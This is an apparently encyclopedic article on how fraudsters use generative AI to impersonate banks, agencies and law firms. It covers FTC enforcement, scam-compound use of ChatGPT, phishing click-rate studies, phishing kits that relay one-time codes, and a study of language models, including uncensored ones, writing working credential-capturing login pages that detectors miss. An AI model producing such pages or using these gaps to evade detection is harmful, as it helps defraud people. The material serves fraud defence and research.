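# AI-enabled impersonation of companies and institutions in fraud

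## How people tell a real institution from a fake one

Institutional impersonation means posing as a company, bank or public body, or as a member of its staff, to obtain money, data or access. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, impostors usually pose as officials and claim that the target owes a fine or road toll, or pose as a bank, utility or delivery firm and report a problem with an account or parcel. Nearly one in three fraud reports that the FTC received in 2025 involved impostors of any kind.

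Fraudsters impersonated companies and institutions by post and telephone long before generative AI (computer models that produce new text, images and speech). AI may change how reliably the familiar signs of a genuine institution distinguish it from a copy, depending on which signs people use.

### Three forms of impersonation

The simplest form of impersonation is posing as a real institution. In a January 2025 letter to a domain registrar (a company that sells web addresses), the FTC (2025) complained that a site at FTC.ReportFraud.site copied the layout, wording and logo of its own fraud-reporting page, reportfraud.ftc.gov. Unlike the real page, the copy had a box for an "acceptance number" or email address.

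A fraudster can also pose as a particular employee. According to an FTC consumer alert, some have claimed that the FTC's chairman was on the line to help the target out of trouble. *Fake FTC Websites Target Unsuspecting Consumers* (Mendoza, 2026) describes a June 2026 variant in which supposed FTC employees contact people by text or WhatsApp, send a photograph of a staff identity card, and then ask for money or financial details to help recover earlier losses. Using a real official's name helps the fraudster because a target who looks it up will find that the person exists and holds the post.

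Some frauds use invented institutions. In December 2024 an FTC official, Greisman (2024), wrote to the domain registrar NameSilo about a site headed "Federal Trade Commission & Fund Recovery", which addressed people who had already paid a scammer. This is the pattern of a recovery scam, in which a fraudster poses as a lawyer or official who can retrieve money the victim lost in an earlier fraud.

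In practice, scams can combine copied and invented institutions. FTC.ReportFraud.site also showed pictures of an apparently fictitious law firm that supposedly worked with the FTC. An invented firm is in one respect harder to expose than a copied one, because people can't call a real firm to check whether it contacted them.

### Two ways to lose the money

Phishing is tricking people into giving up login details, data or money through a message, call or website that poses as a trusted party. In the classic version, the target types a password into a fake page, and the fraudster uses it to log in to the real bank and empty the account. Because the fraudster makes the payment, often from a device the bank has never seen, the bank has some chance of noticing that it isn't the customer.

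In the other kind of loss, the victim makes the payment. The FTC reported in June 2026 that some of the costliest cases start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. The victim moves money to "protect" it, and often the loss is limited only by how much the victim has. According to Quartz, fraudsters sometimes pass the victim to a fake government agent who raises the pressure. Quartz quotes Patty Hsue of the FTC as saying that victims "really move all of their funds," which includes retirement accounts as well as bank balances. An FTC page on impostor scams lists the stories that supposed officials tell, such as frozen assets, back taxes, immigration fees, the threat of prison and protection from scammers. A stronger password doesn't prevent these losses, because the victim logs in correctly and intends to make the payment.

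Some fake sites collect information that a scammer could use to decide whom to call and what story to tell. A July 2024 letter (Greisman, 2024) concerned contactftc.com, a site with a form for the visitor's name, phone number, total losses and a copy of a passport or driving licence.

### Cues and proofs of identity

To tell a real institution from a fake one, people mostly rely on cues, which are signs that they associate with the institution but that others can copy. They rely less on proofs of identity, which are signs that only the institution should be able to produce.

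People judge a letter by its letterhead, seal, signature and official phrasing. They judge a call by the caller's voice, manner and job title, and by the displayed number, which a caller can falsify. In an example from the FTC, the words "I'm calling from the Clerk's Office" are enough to suggest a court. People judge a website by its layout and logo, and an email by its sender's name and signature block. The Federal Register (2024), the US government's journal of official rules, lists lookalike web addresses among impersonation methods, such as rnicrosoft.com, where the letters r and n together look like an m.

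Few things prove that a page or message comes from the institution it names. Only the FTC can publish a page at ftc.gov, unless someone breaks into its systems. An email can carry a digital signature, a code that the sender's system computes with a private key and the recipient's software can check. Publishers can sign photographs and video in much the same way. An ordinary phone call offers almost no such proof, and a paper letter usually offers none, so the recipient has to find the institution's phone number or website independently and ask whether there is a genuine problem. The FTC recommends this, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). It works because a fraudster can sound like a bank much more easily than answer calls to the bank's published number.

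People tend to read even a good proof as though it were a cue. FTC.ReportFraud.site contains nearly the same words as reportfraud.ftc.gov in a different order, and a hurried reader will recognise the words without working out who owns the address. A proof also establishes only a name, so it cannot show that an institution is honest. An invented law firm can own its web address and sign every email correctly.

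### What generative AI adds

Generative AI models learn patterns from very large collections of examples and produce new material that fits those patterns. Language models write computer code, including code for web pages, and fluent text in many languages and whatever register the user wants. Image models make photographs, logos and pictures of documents. Speech models can use a recording of a person to make a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates that person's voice.

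All of these outputs are cues. Even a model that reproduces a bank's prose style perfectly does not have the bank's private key or control of its web address. In 2024 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that fraudsters were using AI to impersonate individuals "with eerie precision and at a much wider scale", a statement reprinted in Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today*. Khan was arguing for a broader rule and gave no measurement there. The precision of an impersonation, rather than its scale, affects how much the recipient can rely on a cue.

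### How much a cue is worth

Suppose someone receives a message and notices a sign S in it, say the right logo. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the message is genuine and the chance that it is fake:

P(genuine | S) = P(S | genuine) × P(genuine) / P(S)

P(fake | S) = P(S | fake) × P(fake) / P(S)

Here P(S | genuine) is the share of genuine contacts that carry the sign, and P(genuine) is the chance the reader would have given before noticing it. Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(S), which is awkward to estimate:

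P(genuine | S) / P(fake | S) = [P(S | genuine) / P(S | fake)] × [P(genuine) / P(fake)]

The left side is the odds that the message is genuine after the reader has seen the sign. The last bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the reader saw it. The bracket between them is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the sign appears in genuine contacts divided by how often it appears in fake ones. A sign with a ratio of 1 doesn't help the reader, because it leaves the odds unchanged.

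In a hypothetical example, 95% of genuine messages are fluent and correctly branded, rather than all of them, because real institutions sometimes send botched emails. If 20% of fakes are also fluent and correctly branded, the likelihood ratio for such a message is 95/20, or 4.75. A reader who started at even odds would then put the probability that the message is genuine at 4.75/5.75, or about 83%. If 90% of fakes meet that standard, the ratio drops to 95/90, or about 1.06, and the probability drops to about 51%.

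| Illustrative case | 20% of fakes look right | 90% of fakes look right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood ratio of a message that looks right | 4.75 | 1.06 |
| Chance it is genuine, starting from even odds | 83% | 51% |
| Chance it is genuine, starting from 1 in 10 | 35% | 10% |
| Chance that a clumsy message is genuine, starting from even odds | 6% | 33% |

The genuine institution and the quality of its messages are the same in both columns, but the messages have lost nearly all their power to reassure people because the fakes improved.

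The row for a starting chance of 1 in 10 is probably more realistic for an unexpected message about money, and there even the older, more useful cue raises that chance only to 35%. The bottom row shows a less obvious loss, which is that bad spelling becomes a weaker warning sign. It was close to conclusive when most fakes were badly written, but once few are, a clumsy message is rare and only mildly suspicious.

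Several cues together can mislead a reader more than one cue alone, because a fraudster whose tools supply one can often supply the others. If logo, tone and layout were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 4.75, their combined ratio would be about 107, and a reader starting from even odds could be 99% sure the institution was real. When the same tools can produce all three, the second and third cues add little to the first, but the reader still feels they have three pieces of evidence.

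A proof of identity remains useful evidence because few fakes carry a valid one, and improving a fake's prose or voice does not change that. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of genuine contacts carried a valid proof and only one fake in a thousand did. A valid proof would then be 950 times as common among genuine contacts as among fakes, and a reader who had put the chance that a contact was genuine at 1 in 10 would raise it to about 99% on seeing one.

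The purpose of a contact also helps show whether it is genuine. Mendoza notes that FTC staff never text people, never send a photograph of their identity card and never ask for money in return for help with recovering losses. A sign that never appears in genuine contacts has a likelihood ratio of zero, however polished the rest of the message is. Fraudsters can fix their spelling, but they can't easily drop the request for money or details, because obtaining these is the purpose of the fraud. In June 2026 the FTC and other federal agencies built a publicity campaign, Never Ever, on this idea. Its partners include the American Bankers Association, Google and Microsoft.

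A request for money is a less useful warning sign when the real institution also asks for money. Reports of government impostors rose 40% in 2025, partly because of messages about overdue tolls that used the names of real collection programs such as E-ZPass and SunPass, according to an FTC notice in the Hays Post (2026). Because drivers do sometimes owe tolls, a demand for one is weak evidence either way, and the recipient still has to look up the operator independently.

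### What the law forbids

The FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, which took effect in the United States on 1 April 2024, prohibits falsely posing as a government body, a business or an officer of either, or misrepresenting an affiliation with one, whether directly or by implication. "Officer" includes ordinary employees and agents, so the rule covers a fake bank clerk as well as a fake chief executive. The falsehood must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect a person's choices or conduct regarding goods or services. It must also occur in commerce, and the Federal Register notice says the rule does not cover parody, costumes or political speech. A forged letterhead violates the rule whether a person or an AI model made it. An invented law firm that claims no tie to any real body seems to fit the wording less neatly, though the older general ban on deceptive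 practices would still apply.

This kind of impersonation was already illegal before the 2024 rule, but the FTC lacked an efficient way to get money back for consumers, because the Supreme Court had held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not obtain refunds through the provision it had relied on in federal court. The rule opened a faster route to refunds and added civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. To win a penalty, the FTC has to show that the defendant knew, or must have known under the circumstances, that the conduct was deceptive and violated the rule.

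In the first year the FTC brought five cases and persuaded registrars to take down 13 websites that posed as the agency itself. By June 2026 it counted a dozen actions and over $70 million in redress for consumers. By late October the totals were 14 actions, more than $80 million and 19 websites, as Mendoza reported. The redress is small beside the $3.5 billion that Americans reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone. Court judgments can make the recoveries look larger than they are. On 22 October 2026, Newsroom America reported a $106.8 million judgment against a debt relief scheme that had posed as banks and government agencies. That single judgment was larger than the redress total the FTC announced a week later.

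The FTC's choice of defendants probably explains part of the gap. Most of those it names are companies that a court can reach, unlike an anonymous WhatsApp account run from abroad. The FTC says Superior Servicing pretended to have ties to the US Department of Education and took millions from student loan borrowers, and a federal court froze the company's assets. In April 2026, the FTC sued Innovative Partners, which allegedly posed as the government and large insurers to sell health plans.

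A few commenters on the draft rule made this point and wanted the FTC to be able to pursue the US firms whose services foreign fraudsters use. A clause in the draft would have allowed this by banning the provision of the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation. Trade groups objected that the clause could catch innocent suppliers unless it required knowledge of the impersonation, and the FTC left it out of the final rule for further study. In September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on whether to update the rule to address online platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams.

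## AI-written messages, forged documents and invented firms

A fraudster posing as a law firm by text message has to write convincing messages and answer the victim's questions in the victim's language and a lawyer's tone, sometimes for weeks. The victim may also ask to see a document. This used to require someone who wrote the language well and could use image-editing software. A language model can now write the messages, and an image model can produce the document within minutes.

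The fullest account of how fraudsters use these tools is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers whom traffickers had brought there. The compounds specialise in romance scams that end in fake investments. From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they spoke to in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to rewrite rough drafts in a set style, such as that of an upper-class professional, to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish and French, and to write replies to messages they pasted in from victims. The interviewers found these people through charities and survivor networks, so the result can't be generalised to all fraud, but it suggests that AI was an everyday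 tool in these compounds by 2025.

A person still copied text between the model and the conversation with the victim. Insiders said that trafficked labour cost less than automated access to a model, and that managers kept the final stage, where the victim pays, for senior staff. Similarly, OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the groups it had banned were adding AI to their existing workflows.

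### Fake lawyers

OpenAI divides these scams into three stages: the "ping", or cold contact; the "zing", which stirs up emotion; and the "sting", which extracts the money. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) follows a recovery scam through all three. The operators of the scam, which OpenAI named "False Witness", were very likely based in Cambodia.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write material for at least six fake law firms. To make contact with people, they put some of it in social media posts and online advertisements for scam recovery services. OpenAI's investigators found no evidence that any state bar had licensed the firms. The firms' street addresses did not appear to exist, and their web addresses did not suit a law firm.

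The scammers tried to gain victims' trust. They wrote comments in the style of attorneys who specialise in helping scam victims, and they invented staff for the firms, using portraits apparently taken from social media or made with AI. In some cases the same "attorney" appeared at several firms. The scammers also impersonated real attorneys. One related website posed as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online fraud, and its "file a complaint" button led to an impostor's Telegram account. In private chats, the supposed lawyers claimed that the International Criminal Court, which tries people for crimes such as genocide, was supervising their work. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all of the victim's money.

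Targets then had to pay a "service fee" of 15% of the supposedly recovered money before the firm would release it. This was roughly consistent with the firm's earlier promise, since it claimed by then to have done its work. Other targets paid "consultation fees" or deposits to activate an account. The scammers asked for cryptocurrency and a screenshot of each transfer.

Some of the accounts also used OpenAI's models to forge paperwork, including attorney registration records, a New York State Bar Association membership card, and confidentiality agreements. The agreements may have been the most useful, because a promise not to discuss the case discourages the victim from talking to a relative or bank clerk who might raise doubts. A membership card only helps to settle doubts the victim already has.

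The scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from targets, sometimes asking for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. The fraud itself was not new. According to the FBI, people reported losing over $9.9 million to fictitious law firms between February 2023 and February 2024. AI seems to have helped this group mainly by letting people who could not write like an American lawyer pose as one in long conversations.

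An August 2025 FBI alert, which OpenAI links to the same scam, lists some tricks that need no AI. The supposed lawyers know the exact amounts and dates of the victim's earlier transfers. A victim could easily take this as proof that the lawyers are genuine, because an investigator would have those records, but so would the original thief and anyone the thief sold them to. The scammers also cite regulators that don't exist, such as an "International Financial Trading Commission", and put victims into WhatsApp groups with supposed attorneys and foreign bank staff.

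The FBI advises people to ask for video verification, documentation or a photo of the lawyer's licence, and to assume that a lawyer who provides none of these is a fake. Refusing to show a licence is still suspicious, but a photo of one is now weak evidence because scammers can forge registration records on demand. It is safer to look the lawyer up in the state's own register and call the number listed there, which also exposes an impostor using a real attorney's name.

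### Fake police

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network that posed as law enforcement and as staff of gambling sites. The network also ran romance scams and sold fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold. It very likely worked from Cambodia, in or around the city of Poipet. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

The scammers messaged targets on WhatsApp and Telegram, using ChatGPT to write and translate their side of the conversation. In the police version, they used fear, telling targets that they had committed serious crimes and had to pay a fine. Across its schemes, the network pressed people to act fast and keep the conversation secret, and it generated images of passports and legal notices. Much as in "False Witness", targets transferred the money and then sent a screenshot as proof.

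OpenAI doesn't say which police forces the network impersonated, or how many targets got the police story rather than one of the others. But the mix of stories suggests that a group that already has workers, messaging accounts and a language model can impersonate a new institution with very little extra effort, so a warning about one fake agency may go out of date quickly.

The accounts also contained records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts, so some of the people typing the threats may have been victims of the same organisation.

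### What the fraudsters' own messages can establish

Much of what OpenAI knows about these operations comes from what the scammers typed or pasted into ChatGPT, which is good evidence of what they wanted written but not of what happened next. Their messages suggest that "False Witness" took thousands of dollars from individual victims and that the July network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI could not verify the losses in either case.

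The figures could be too high or too low. Gressel and colleagues found that managers in the compounds enforced strict quotas with threats and violence, so workers may well exaggerate their progress when they report to supervisors. But OpenAI sees only the work that passes through its own products, so it would miss a group that ran a model on its own computers.

There is some outside confirmation for "False Witness". The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings, and OpenAI found the lawyer personas on a range of websites. Only an experiment could show how many victims would have disengaged if the messages had been in broken English.

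### Does AI-written phishing persuade people?

The strongest evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers sent test emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For employees who had left traces online, software searched for their email address, and language models condensed the results into a profile, chose a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser, and wrote a matching email. A senior researcher wrote personalised emails to another 100 people, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received either a generic password-reset notice written by people or a generic survey invitation written by AI.

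| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent. The table uses emails delivered throughout.

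The generic AI-written email did about as badly as the human template, although the two told different stories and so aren't directly comparable. Personalisation did help, but probably by less than the paper's "almost triples" suggests, because most of the generic emails went to people with no web presence, who may click less anyway. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have a web presence. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and on how much information was public, and averaged about 6%. Personalised emails got roughly 1.8 times that average, but this is a rough figure because each subgroup had only about 100 people.

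The human expert still beat the AI comfortably, even though the sample was small enough that the true rate could be from about 16% to 33%. But the AI's emails cost only about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click, while the researcher needed about half an hour of work per click. A criminal who wants many victims and doesn't mind who they are would presumably choose the cheaper method.

An attacker today would probably get higher click rates than these. Staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, and the personalised emails came from small models that run on a single graphics card and are far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

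The AI's messages were less effective when it had more information about the target. Only 6.3% of the people with the longest profiles clicked, compared with more than 12% of the others. Czybik and colleagues found that with more material, the model paraphrased more heavily and kept less closely to the facts it had collected.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 US workers, showing them AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personal detail, from the employer's name up to a colleague and a shared project. The odds that a participant would say they'd open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. Details that matched a person's real routine made the message credible, while wrong or vague ones made it look fake. Messages from a named person who mentioned a colleague also did better than messages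 from a department, which hints that an institution's name alone persuades people less than a personal connection. However, the researchers only looked for that pattern afterwards, and the participants knew that every email was fake.

An earlier and smaller experiment had more dramatic results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 participants into four groups. In the control group, which received arbitrary phishing emails, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails with some human help. Each group had about 25 people, so one person shifts the rate by four points. The gap between 12% and 54% probably reflects the tailoring of the emails. It can't be an effect of AI authorship, since the human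 experts did just as well.

The same two numbers appear in *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies of AI-written phishing, which cites an industry figure of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing operations against roughly 12% for traditional ones. If that figure comes from this experiment, it describes about a hundred study participants and no criminal campaigns. Chen and colleagues complain that most of the research they reviewed tests whether the text looks like plausible phishing, and that much less of it measures clicks, disclosure or payment.

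"False Witness" relied mostly on a long conversation, so a single email is a poor model of it. Gressel and colleagues ran a test closer to that situation. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% (ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (four people) for the person.

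The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they recommended a different app, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. The test is better evidence that an AI system can keep up a false identity through a week of conversation. A few volunteers had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know too much.

### Wording and reach

In its February publication on scams and political influence campaigns, OpenAI judged that AI content "does not appear to have been the decisive factor". Some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views, apparently because popular accounts had posted them, while others from the same batch drew almost none. Paid advertisements seem to have brought in the targets of a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia.

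This is reasonable as far as it goes. Posts from one batch are probably of similar quality, so a large difference in views between them must come mostly from somewhere else. But views measure only the first of the three stages. The number of victims is roughly

victims = people reached × share who respond × share of those who pay

OpenAI's comparison concerns the first term. The German experiment held that term fixed, measured a step towards the second, and found that wording mattered. Raising the response rate from about 6% to 10% adds as many responses as reaching nearly twice as many people. Neither provides much evidence about the third term.

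Wording and reach also overlap, because translation lets scams reach more people. Chinese-speaking managers can supervise Indonesian-speaking staff through ChatGPT, and staff at a compound in Cambodia can pose as a lawyer when writing to Americans. OpenAI sells the models, and its scam cases include no matched comparison with operations that didn't use AI. Its conclusion is plausible for how scams find their targets, but the evidence from the week-long chats points the other way for what happens once a target replies.

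### Can software recognise the messages?

Ordinary email filters do badly at catching these messages. Czybik and colleagues arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through, but also tested how many it would have flagged, which was 1 of 3,949. Filters do better once they have processed emails from a campaign and can check for details it reuses, such as a sender's name.

Chen and colleagues tested ten detectors built specifically for phishing on collections of human-written and AI-written messages. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for sorting no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on the AI-written collections, and the best performer on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The collections differed in other ways too, so AI authorship may not explain the whole drop.

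A more controlled comparison kept the instructions the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing messages. On one model's output, that same detector caught 7.4% of the messages, while another detector caught 87.8%. A good score against one model is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do against another.

AI also makes phishing harder to detect by changing genuine messages. In human-written text, Chen and colleagues found that combinations of persuasive techniques, such as an appeal to authority together with friendliness, were more common in phishing than in harmless mail. In AI-written text, most of that difference disappeared or even reversed, because harmless AI-written messages are full of the same techniques. A persuasive tone was therefore little help in distinguishing AI-written phishing from harmless AI-written mail.

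Language models can also detect fraudulent messages, though the results depend heavily on the question asked. Heiding and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scored well above 90% at recognising the intention behind emails, with few false alarms. But even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most mail is genuine. Suppose a filter catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages, and one message in a thousand is fake. Out of 100,000 messages, it will flag 90 fakes and 999 genuine ones. Those 999 are false rejections, meaning genuine contacts treated as fakes, and some will be messages from real banks.

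Fraud is even harder to detect in long conversations. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam dialogues through three widely used content filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the filters detected none of them. Such filters are meant to catch openly harmful content, but a scammer building trust mostly sends friendly, harmless messages. A fake lawyer who asks politely about a client's losses would probably go undetected for the same reason.

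*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on a task closer to what an ordinary person faces. The models had to label 2,742 real samples "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". Many of the samples were screenshots that people had posted online to ask whether something was a scam. The best two models got 64% and 65% right, while answering "scam" every time would have scored 47%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better, but even a better model couldn't tell whether every sample was a scam from its text alone. The researchers had labelled 802 samples (29%) "uncertain" because even expert annotators couldn't decide without outside information, such as the sender's address or where a link led.

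## Copied websites and login pages

Many fraudulent messages carry a link, and what the fraudster gains depends on the page it opens. A fake login page has to look enough like the real one for visitors to start typing. Its form has to accept what they type, and the software behind it has to store the details or send them to the fraudster. Visitors can judge only how the page looks. Even a crude copy of a bank's website may be good enough for a fraudster if it saves passwords.

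### Phishing kits

Fraudsters had a cheap way to make fake login pages before language models could write web pages. They used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of files for running such pages. *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (Venturi, Colajanni and colleagues, 2022) describes the first kits as simple pages with a short program that recorded passwords. The fraudster put the files on a web server and started sending messages.

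*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits, the software behind fake websites, from 2020 to 2023. Most of the kits reused much the same code. Nearly half blocked visitors from sources such as search engines and security companies, which helped the fake sites stay off blocklists. Some kits emailed the stolen details to the fraudster, and others sent them to an automated account on the messaging app Telegram. The researchers checked 292 of these accounts every three hours for 101 days and collected 8,635 messages, which included details of 370 credit cards, 509 pairs of usernames and passwords, and 425 one-time codes that victims had received by text.

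Criminal groups also rent out kits. In June 2026 Google sued a China-based network over a kit named Outsider. The Hacker News' *Google sues Chinese smishing network* (2026) reports that customers paid $88 a week for more than 290 templates of trusted institutions' websites and a live view of what victims typed. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* links the network to 9,000 fake websites and estimates the losses "in the millions". The FBI estimates losses of $1.9 billion since July 2023, from about 3.87 million stolen cards. That is roughly $490 a card, so the FBI may have multiplied the number of cards by a standard amount.

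The live view matters because a password or card number alone is often not enough. Many banks text the customer a one-time code before they approve a new device. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026), which covers a dozen Chinese-language kit services, describes how operators get this code. The operator watches the victim's details arrive and uses them at once, which makes the real bank send the victim a code. The victim types the code into the fake page, and the operator uses it before it expires. Often the operator can then add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phone and shop with it.

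Sellers of these kits have started helping customers make pages with AI. According to Google's complaint, Outsider's sellers told customers how to have an AI tool write a page's code, which the customers then pasted into the kit. Darcula, a rival service, has replaced its fixed templates with an AI page generator that copies a website when given its address. In both cases, the kit still collects the information that victims enter.

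### Can a language model do the whole job?

In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could replace phishing kits. They sent 30,192 requests to 14 models for login pages imitating Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the US bank Wells Fargo. They didn't correct the code, because they assumed an attacker who couldn't program. Four of the models were large commercial ones, six were small models that anyone can download, and four were small "uncensored" models, which are downloadable models that someone has altered so that they rarely refuse. All 14 date from 2025 or earlier.

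Software then opened each page, typed in made-up details, submitted them and checked whether a file containing them appeared. Of every 1,000 requests, about 968 produced some output, 931 produced a page that displayed properly, and 361 produced a page that worked, which is 38.7% of those that displayed properly. These rates are slightly inflated because the researchers redid 9,383 pages with more specific requests after finding problems such as missing brand elements.

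Of the pages that displayed but didn't work, 41% accepted the visitor's details and reported success but saved nothing, which was the most common fault. Another 23% didn't respond when the form was submitted, and 11% had no form at all. The models were much better at building the visible part of the page than the part that collects the visitor's details.

Even with a success rate of 36% per request, an attacker can get a working page by testing each one with a false password and requesting another if it fails. This takes an average of 1/0.361, or about 2.8, requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 22 seconds and a fifth of a cent per page, and about 70% of requests to it produced a working page, so each working page took about half a minute and cost about a third of a cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, took 93 seconds and cost 71 cents per page. It succeeded far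 less often, which raises the cost of a working page to about $2.60. That is still much less than the $88 a week Outsider's customers pay, although their payment also covers the live view and the other tools.

For comparison, Ji and colleagues examined 64 real phishing kits that imitated the same four brands and counted 37 (57.8%) as working. Three models had higher rates: GPT-4.1 from OpenAI (89.7% of its displayed pages), Llama 4 from Meta (79.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (70.9%).

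The comparison is rough because the researchers tested the two groups differently. For kits, they checked the address to which stolen details would be sent. They couldn't verify 13 kits because that address was still a blank placeholder, which a real user would fill in. Without those 13, the kits' rate is 37 out of 51, or 73%, and only two models exceed it. An AI page also counted as "working" if it saved a password to a file, which is well short of capturing a one-time code while it is still valid.

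### How good the copies looked

The researchers recruited 61 people to view screenshots of AI-made pages side by side with the real ones and rate their similarity from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The mean rating was 2.02. The paper describes this as "moderately similar", but the survey's label for a score of 2 was "slightly similar". Style and layout most often influenced the ratings, followed by missing or broken logos. Wells Fargo, which had the most complicated login page, got the lowest scores.

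The mean doesn't quite describe the models' typical output, because the researchers deliberately chose pages from across the range of quality. The ratings also measure how closely a page resembles the original, not how well it deceives, and no participant had to decide whether a page was genuine. Someone who has just received a text about a locked account sees only the fake and has to compare it with a memory of the real page, so a page that scores 2 beside the original could still fool that person.

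Automated checks found the brand's name on 84.4% of the AI pages and 90.6% of the real kits. They found a recognisable logo on only 18.2% of the AI pages, compared with 42.2% of the real kits, because a kit usually includes the company's own image file, while a model has to redraw the logo in code.

The logo figures are probably too low for both AI pages and kits, because the recognition tool seems to have had trouble with the Wells Fargo logo. It found that logo on none of the AI pages and none of the 19 Wells Fargo kits, although a separate detector that matches logos recognised nine of those kits. For the other three brands, the tool found a logo on 24% of AI pages and 60% of kits, which makes the kits' advantage even clearer.

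### Why the uncensored models did worse

The table combines the study's counts for each model or group. The last column gives the share of displayed pages that the logo-matching detector flagged.

| Model or group | Mean similarity (1 to 5) | Working pages per 1,000 requests | Flagged by the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 855 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.94 | 702 | 48% |
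| Llama 4 | 2.36 | 778 | 20% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.20 | 273 | 6% |
| Six small downloadable models | 1.84 | 270 | 11% |
| Four uncensored models | 1.66 | 225 | 3% |
| All 14 models | 2.02 | 361 | 15.5% |

The uncensored models almost always produced something, but a working fake requires several files that fit together, and removing a model's refusals doesn't improve its coding. Their poor results are most likely due to their small size, since the six unaltered small models did nearly as badly, and the difference in similarity between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. The uncensored models also couldn't take images as input, so they never worked from a screenshot of the real page, whereas the others sometimes did.

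Ji and colleagues limit this conclusion to small models because strong uncensored ones weren't consistently available to test. A large uncensored model might do as well as GPT-4.1. Commercial models have also become much better at programming since 2025, so the faults that stopped most of these pages from working are probably rarer now.

GPT-5.1 is more capable than GPT-4.1, but it mostly wrote generic login pages without the brand's name, and many of its pages sent the visitor to another site without saving anything. Its safety training could be the cause, though Ji and colleagues don't claim to know.

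### Why a logo detector missed most of them

The detector, Phishpedia, looks for a known brand's logo in a screenshot of a page. It flagged 15.5% of the AI pages and 53.1% of the kits. It can't match a page without a recognisable logo, so it was best at catching the most faithful copies. It flagged two-thirds of GPT-4.1's pages and almost none of those made by the uncensored models.

The 15.5% figure therefore mixes two kinds of miss. Some of the unflagged pages, including most of GPT-5.1's, hardly impersonated anyone, so a detector can reasonably ignore them. The more worrying misses are pages that print the bank's name above a password box but have no logo. Ji and colleagues recommend treating a brand name next to a login or payment form as a warning sign by itself. They also suggest checking a page's styling, because the models often left out the font settings that large companies specify.

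The styling check could wrongly flag many legitimate sites. Many honest small businesses now build their websites with AI, and their pages may well have the same quirks. The study compared the fakes with only four genuine pages, all from large companies, so it provides no estimate of how often such errors would occur.

AI-made fake pages can look alike even when their code differs. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that each page from Darcula's generator is unique, which makes it hard for software to recognise a fake by code it has seen before. Ji and colleagues found that 73% of the pages in their study fell into the largest group of near-identical-looking designs from the model that made them. Darcula's generator copies visual elements from the live website, so it may reproduce the logos and fonts that the models in the study left out.

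### AI website builders

Ji and colleagues left out hosting (putting a page on a server where victims can reach it) and takedown, in which a hosting company or registrar removes a fake page. AI website builders make hosting easy. The user describes a site in ordinary language, and the service writes it and usually publishes it at an address of its own.

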